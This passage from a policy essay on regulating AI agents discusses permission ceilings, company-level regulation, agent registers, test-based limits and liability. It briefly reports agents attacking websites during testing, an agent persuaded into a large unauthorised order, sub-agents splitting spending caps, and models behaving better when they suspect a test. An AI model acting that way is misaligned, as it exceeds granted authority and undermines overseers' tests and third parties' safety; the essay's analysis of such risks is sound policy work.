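Permission rules are harder to apply when a developer runs agents on its own computers, because the developer sets the limits and outsiders can't see them. MacCarthy and Beier (2026), in *It's Time to Regulate the AI Development Process*, argue that the incidents of summer 2026 exposed this gap. Agents attacked Hugging Face and government websites during research and testing, before the developers had released the models. Rules for releasing models and rules for commercial deployers therefore applied too late to help. Developers are reportedly investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which experiments went wrong.

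Regulators may not hear about such cases. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* notes that OpenAI didn't report a May 2026 incident involving RubyGems, a library of software packages. OpenAI also hasn't said whether it told the EU's AI Office about a June breach of an Australian government health portal. The article suggests this may be partly because it is unclear what the law requires developers to report.

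The most direct remedy is still a permission rule. A law could bar developers from connecting a hacking test to the internet unless the network blocks all but a short list of addresses. But to enforce the rule, a regulator would need access to the company to inspect its test systems.

### Regulating the company

Ball and Ramakrishnan would make the company the main target of regulation. Their sample wording would cover any developer that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. They estimate that five to ten US firms work at the frontier. The regulator could then examine everything such a firm does, including how it uses models internally, guards its research secrets and checks staff who might sabotage its safety systems.

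They give several reasons for preferring this to a trigger based on the model. A hundred small models working together may be as dangerous as one large one, even if each falls below the compute threshold. Two models in the same company may be riskier together, for example if one is a skilled agent and the other knows about biological weapons. A trigger based on dangerous behaviour would also give developers a reason not to look for such behaviour.

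A company-based rule avoids disputes about what counts as a new model. The developer could report at regular intervals on any major capability or dangerous tendency it had found, and report big decisions in between, whether it called them releases, updates or new training methods. The duties could be as light as publishing information or as heavy as the constant inspection of nuclear plants, and Ball and Ramakrishnan don't choose between them.

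A developer might split its spending among subsidiaries to stay below $1 billion. Defenders of the threshold reply that banking and labour law already treat companies under common control as one, and that evasion would be obvious in such a small industry. This is convincing for the largest developers, but it doesn't help with an efficient developer that really does spend only $900 million. Gardhouse and colleagues likewise complain that the laws in California and New York may miss capable agents from smaller firms.

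Regulating companies is the best answer to the internal-use objection, but it does little about the invoice agent, whose deployer spends far less than the threshold.

### Staged authority and acts no agent may perform

Hacker and Holweg propose rules for ordinary deployers on the contracts their agents make. Suppose the company also lets an agent order office supplies, and the agent's manifest sets a limit of €10,000. If a seller's agent persuades it to order €60,000 of furniture, the company would owe the full amount under their proposal, unless the seller knew or should have known about the limit. They take the idea from German business law, where internal restrictions on a director's authority generally don't affect outsiders.

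The company could protect itself by publishing the limit. Each agent would carry a standard grade of authority, which people would see as a traffic-light colour and other software would read from a certificate. If the certificate showed a limit of €10,000, the seller couldn't rely on the furniture order. The manifest would then have legal force outside the company, which would give deployers a reason to write it carefully.

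This proposal protects deployers better than customers. Hacker and Holweg suggest that Air Canada's chatbot could have signalled that it could sell tickets but not grant discounts, which would have made its promise of a discount void. A passenger who trusted the chatbot and missed the signal would have borne the cost, so the proposal is fair only if people notice and understand the colours.

They also want a statutory list of transactions that agents may not conclude, or may conclude only with extra safeguards. It could include selling a company's core assets, changing its corporate structure, and making commitments above a standard value, such as €1 million, depending on the sector. German law already prevents a human general agent from selling the whole business. The list would stop the worst mistakes, provided the law added together the values of contracts that an agent had split.

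They would require scheduled human reviews for high-risk uses under the AI Act, with minimum intervals and written records. They considered going further by creating a category of "GPAI agents", with duties like those for general-purpose models. A coding agent that installs security updates on laptops worldwide could do enormous damage, yet it fits none of the Act's high-risk categories. It is also cheaper to fix an agent's risks once at the source if many businesses build on it.

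They decided against the new category for now, mainly because they think most of the risk starts in the underlying model, which the Act already covers. More duties would also be costly for the small firms that build agents. The first reason is open to question, because the invoice agent's risks were very different across the four versions of its manifest, even though the model was the same.

### Registering agents and refusing the rest

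A seller can check an agent's certificate only if somebody reliable issued it. Hadfield proposes national registers for frontier models and for agents. To register a model, its developer would confidentially tell the government how it trained and tested the model and what it knows about the risks. The developer wouldn't have to meet any safety standard. Registering an agent would link it to a person or company that others could sue.

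Buyers of models, and anyone doing business with an agent, would have to check the registration, much as employers check that a new worker may legally work. The government could then shut down a model or an agent by suspending its registration. Suspending a model's registration would be as blunt as the order on Fable 5, but suspending one agent's registration would leave the others working.

The AI AGENT Act, which US Senator Mark Warner released as a discussion draft on 29 June, would apply a similar idea to online shopping and other dealings with large platforms (Goodman, 2026, *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray into Agentic AI Regulation*). Platforms with at least 50 million US customers would have to admit agents that a user had authorised in a "transparent, documented, scope-limited, and revocable manner". The agent's provider would register it with the Federal Trade Commission, and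 the agent would have to keep real-time records and act in the user's interest. It couldn't pass its authority to another agent without the user's express permission.

Goodman doubts that the technology is ready, because agents' explanations of their actions don't reliably show why they acted. The Supreme Court also made the Commission less independent when it ruled in *Trump v. Slaughter* that the president can dismiss its members, which makes a power to register or refuse agents more open to political abuse.

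Agents that create other agents need a further rule. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes that each sub-agent receive a credential derived from its parent's, with a ceiling on its permissions. The sub-agents also need to share that ceiling. Otherwise, an agent with a €10,000 limit could start 20 sub-agents with the same limit, and the sub-agents could together spend €200,000.

With credentials in place, a law could require banks, platforms and websites to refuse agents without a defined scope. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) explains how a verifiable chain of authority would help settle who is responsible for a transaction. But a duty to refuse would also give platforms an excuse to exclude competitors, as Perplexity accuses Amazon of doing. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) suggests three principles that would make such abuse harder.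 Users should ordinarily be entitled to reach services through agents they have authorised. Agents should disclose whom they act for and why, and platforms should disclose how they treat agents. Platforms should have to justify any restriction by pointing to concrete or reasonably expected harm.

A strict duty to refuse would also be easy to evade, because an unregistered agent can log in as its user. A bank could instead apply a low limit to every order that has neither a valid agent credential nor a fresh approval from the customer, so that an agent would gain nothing by pretending to be human.

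### Ceilings that rise when a model passes tests

Permission rules and model rules can also work together. A regulator could start every agent with a low ceiling and raise it as evidence about the model accumulates. For invoice agents, the scheme might look like this:

| Evidence about the model | What the agent may do alone |
|---|---|
| None | Draft payments for a clerk |
| Passed 299 forged-invoice tests without a failure | Pay up to €1,000 |
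| Passed 2,995 such tests without a failure | Pay up to €10,000 |

The numbers come from a simple calculation. If a model really fell for 1% of forged invoices, its chance of passing 299 independent tests in a row would be just under 5%. Showing with the same confidence that it falls for fewer than 0.1% takes about ten times as many tests:

```
0.99^n  ≤ 0.05   →   n = 299
0.999^n ≤ 0.05   →   n = 2,995
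```

The expected loss from each forged invoice would then be at most €10 under either ceiling (1% of €1,000 or 0.1% of €10,000). A regulator could choose a lower figure, but the developer would then need to run more tests.

A commentary in Fortune (2026) argues that regulating by tests is practically impossible, because regulators would have to anticipate every task, tool and context, including tools that don't exist yet. It recommends continuous evaluation in real use. The objection is strong against a single certificate for a general-purpose model, but weaker against the scheme in the table, where the agent has two tools and the test covers one kind of fraud. If the company gave the agent a web browser, the old results would be weak evidence about the new risks, and the ceiling should drop until someone has tested the new combination.

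The scheme has other weaknesses. Some models behave better when they suspect a test, and fraudsters will invent forgeries that the testers didn't think of. Wanting to pass would give developers a reason to test more, but also to choose easy tests. An independent tester would have to write the forged invoices, keep them secret and repeat the tests whenever the developer changed the model.

### Who would write and inspect the lists

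No regulator could write a manifest for every agent. The deployer knows which suppliers it pays, so it is the obvious one to write the detailed list. The regulator could set a few numbers, such as the amount above which a person must approve a payment, and require banks to enforce them. It would need to revise those numbers occasionally. Tool makers would have to describe what each tool can do and update the description when they add a function, because the deployer may not notice the change.

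Inspecting deployers one by one would take far too long. A German draft law, which Gardhouse and colleagues cite, proposed 100 full-time posts for the national body that will enforce the AI Act. Suppose all 100 people did nothing but inspect agents, at one deployer a day for 200 days a year:

```
100 × 200 = 20,000 deployers a year
300,000 deployers ÷ 20,000 = 15 years
```

If Germany had 300,000 deployers, each could expect a visit every 15 years. Inspecting the banks would be much quicker.

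Model-side rules need fewer inspectors but more expensive ones. The EU's AI Office had 125 staff in late 2025, and only some of them work on enforcement. METR employs 30 people just to evaluate models, mostly for risks from agents. Gardhouse and colleagues compared base salaries for technical staff:

| Employer | Annual base salary |
|---|---|
| EU AI Office, senior roles | $52,000 to $109,000 |
| UK AI Security Institute, senior roles | $126,000 to $175,000 |
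| METR | $200,000 to $340,000 |

One hundred specialists would cost $10.9 million a year in base pay at the top of the first range and $34 million at the top of METR's. Even the higher figure is small for the EU, so its rigid hiring rules and pay scales may be a bigger obstacle than the total cost.

Hadfield and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark propose "regulatory markets", in which the government sets the outcome it wants and licenses competing private firms to make deployers meet it. For invoice agents, the outcome might be a maximum rate of fraudulent payments. Each licensed firm would write its own technical rules and check the deployers that chose it. Competition could produce better tests, but deployers would be tempted to pick the most lenient firm. The government would therefore still need the expertise to check the firms' results and withdraw licences from those that missed the target.

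### What liability can and can't replace

Liability could replace some of these lists. If deployers had to pay for the harm their agents caused, they would have a reason to set sensible limits themselves, and the law wouldn't need to specify a number. The invoice company already has this incentive when its own €9,500 is at risk. It has less reason to stop the agent from leaking a supplier's bank details, because the supplier suffers the loss.

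To recover that loss, the supplier has to find the deployer, prove what went wrong and sue someone who can pay. A register of agents would help with the first, and records of each tool call with the second. The AI Act gives people no right to sue, although they can rely on other EU laws. The Regulatory Review's *Regulating Agentic Artificial Intelligence* describes a proposal to treat flawed training data as a manufacturing defect. Victims could then sue the developer as well, but they would still have to show that the data, rather than a badly written manifest, caused the error.

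Permission rules can make such cases simpler, because a court need not study the model to see that an agent broke a numerical limit. Under Warner's draft, courts would presume that a certified agent provider had met its duties unless the other side showed otherwise. This would reward careful firms, but it could also protect a provider whose certifier had missed an obvious fault.

Insurers might set limits before regulators do. Boddy and Joseph suggest basing premiums on an agent's measured agency, and note that car insurers helped push for airbags. Nobody can yet measure agency reliably, but an insurer could already charge less to insure an agent with a payment cap that the bank enforces.

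Neither liability nor insurance works well for very large losses. A software firm with €2 million in assets can't pay for €50 million of damage, and once the damage it could cause exceeds its assets, it has little financial reason to prevent even greater damage. Compulsory insurance could cover part of the difference, but it wouldn't help the victims of someone who ran an open-weight agent anonymously, because they would have nobody to sue.
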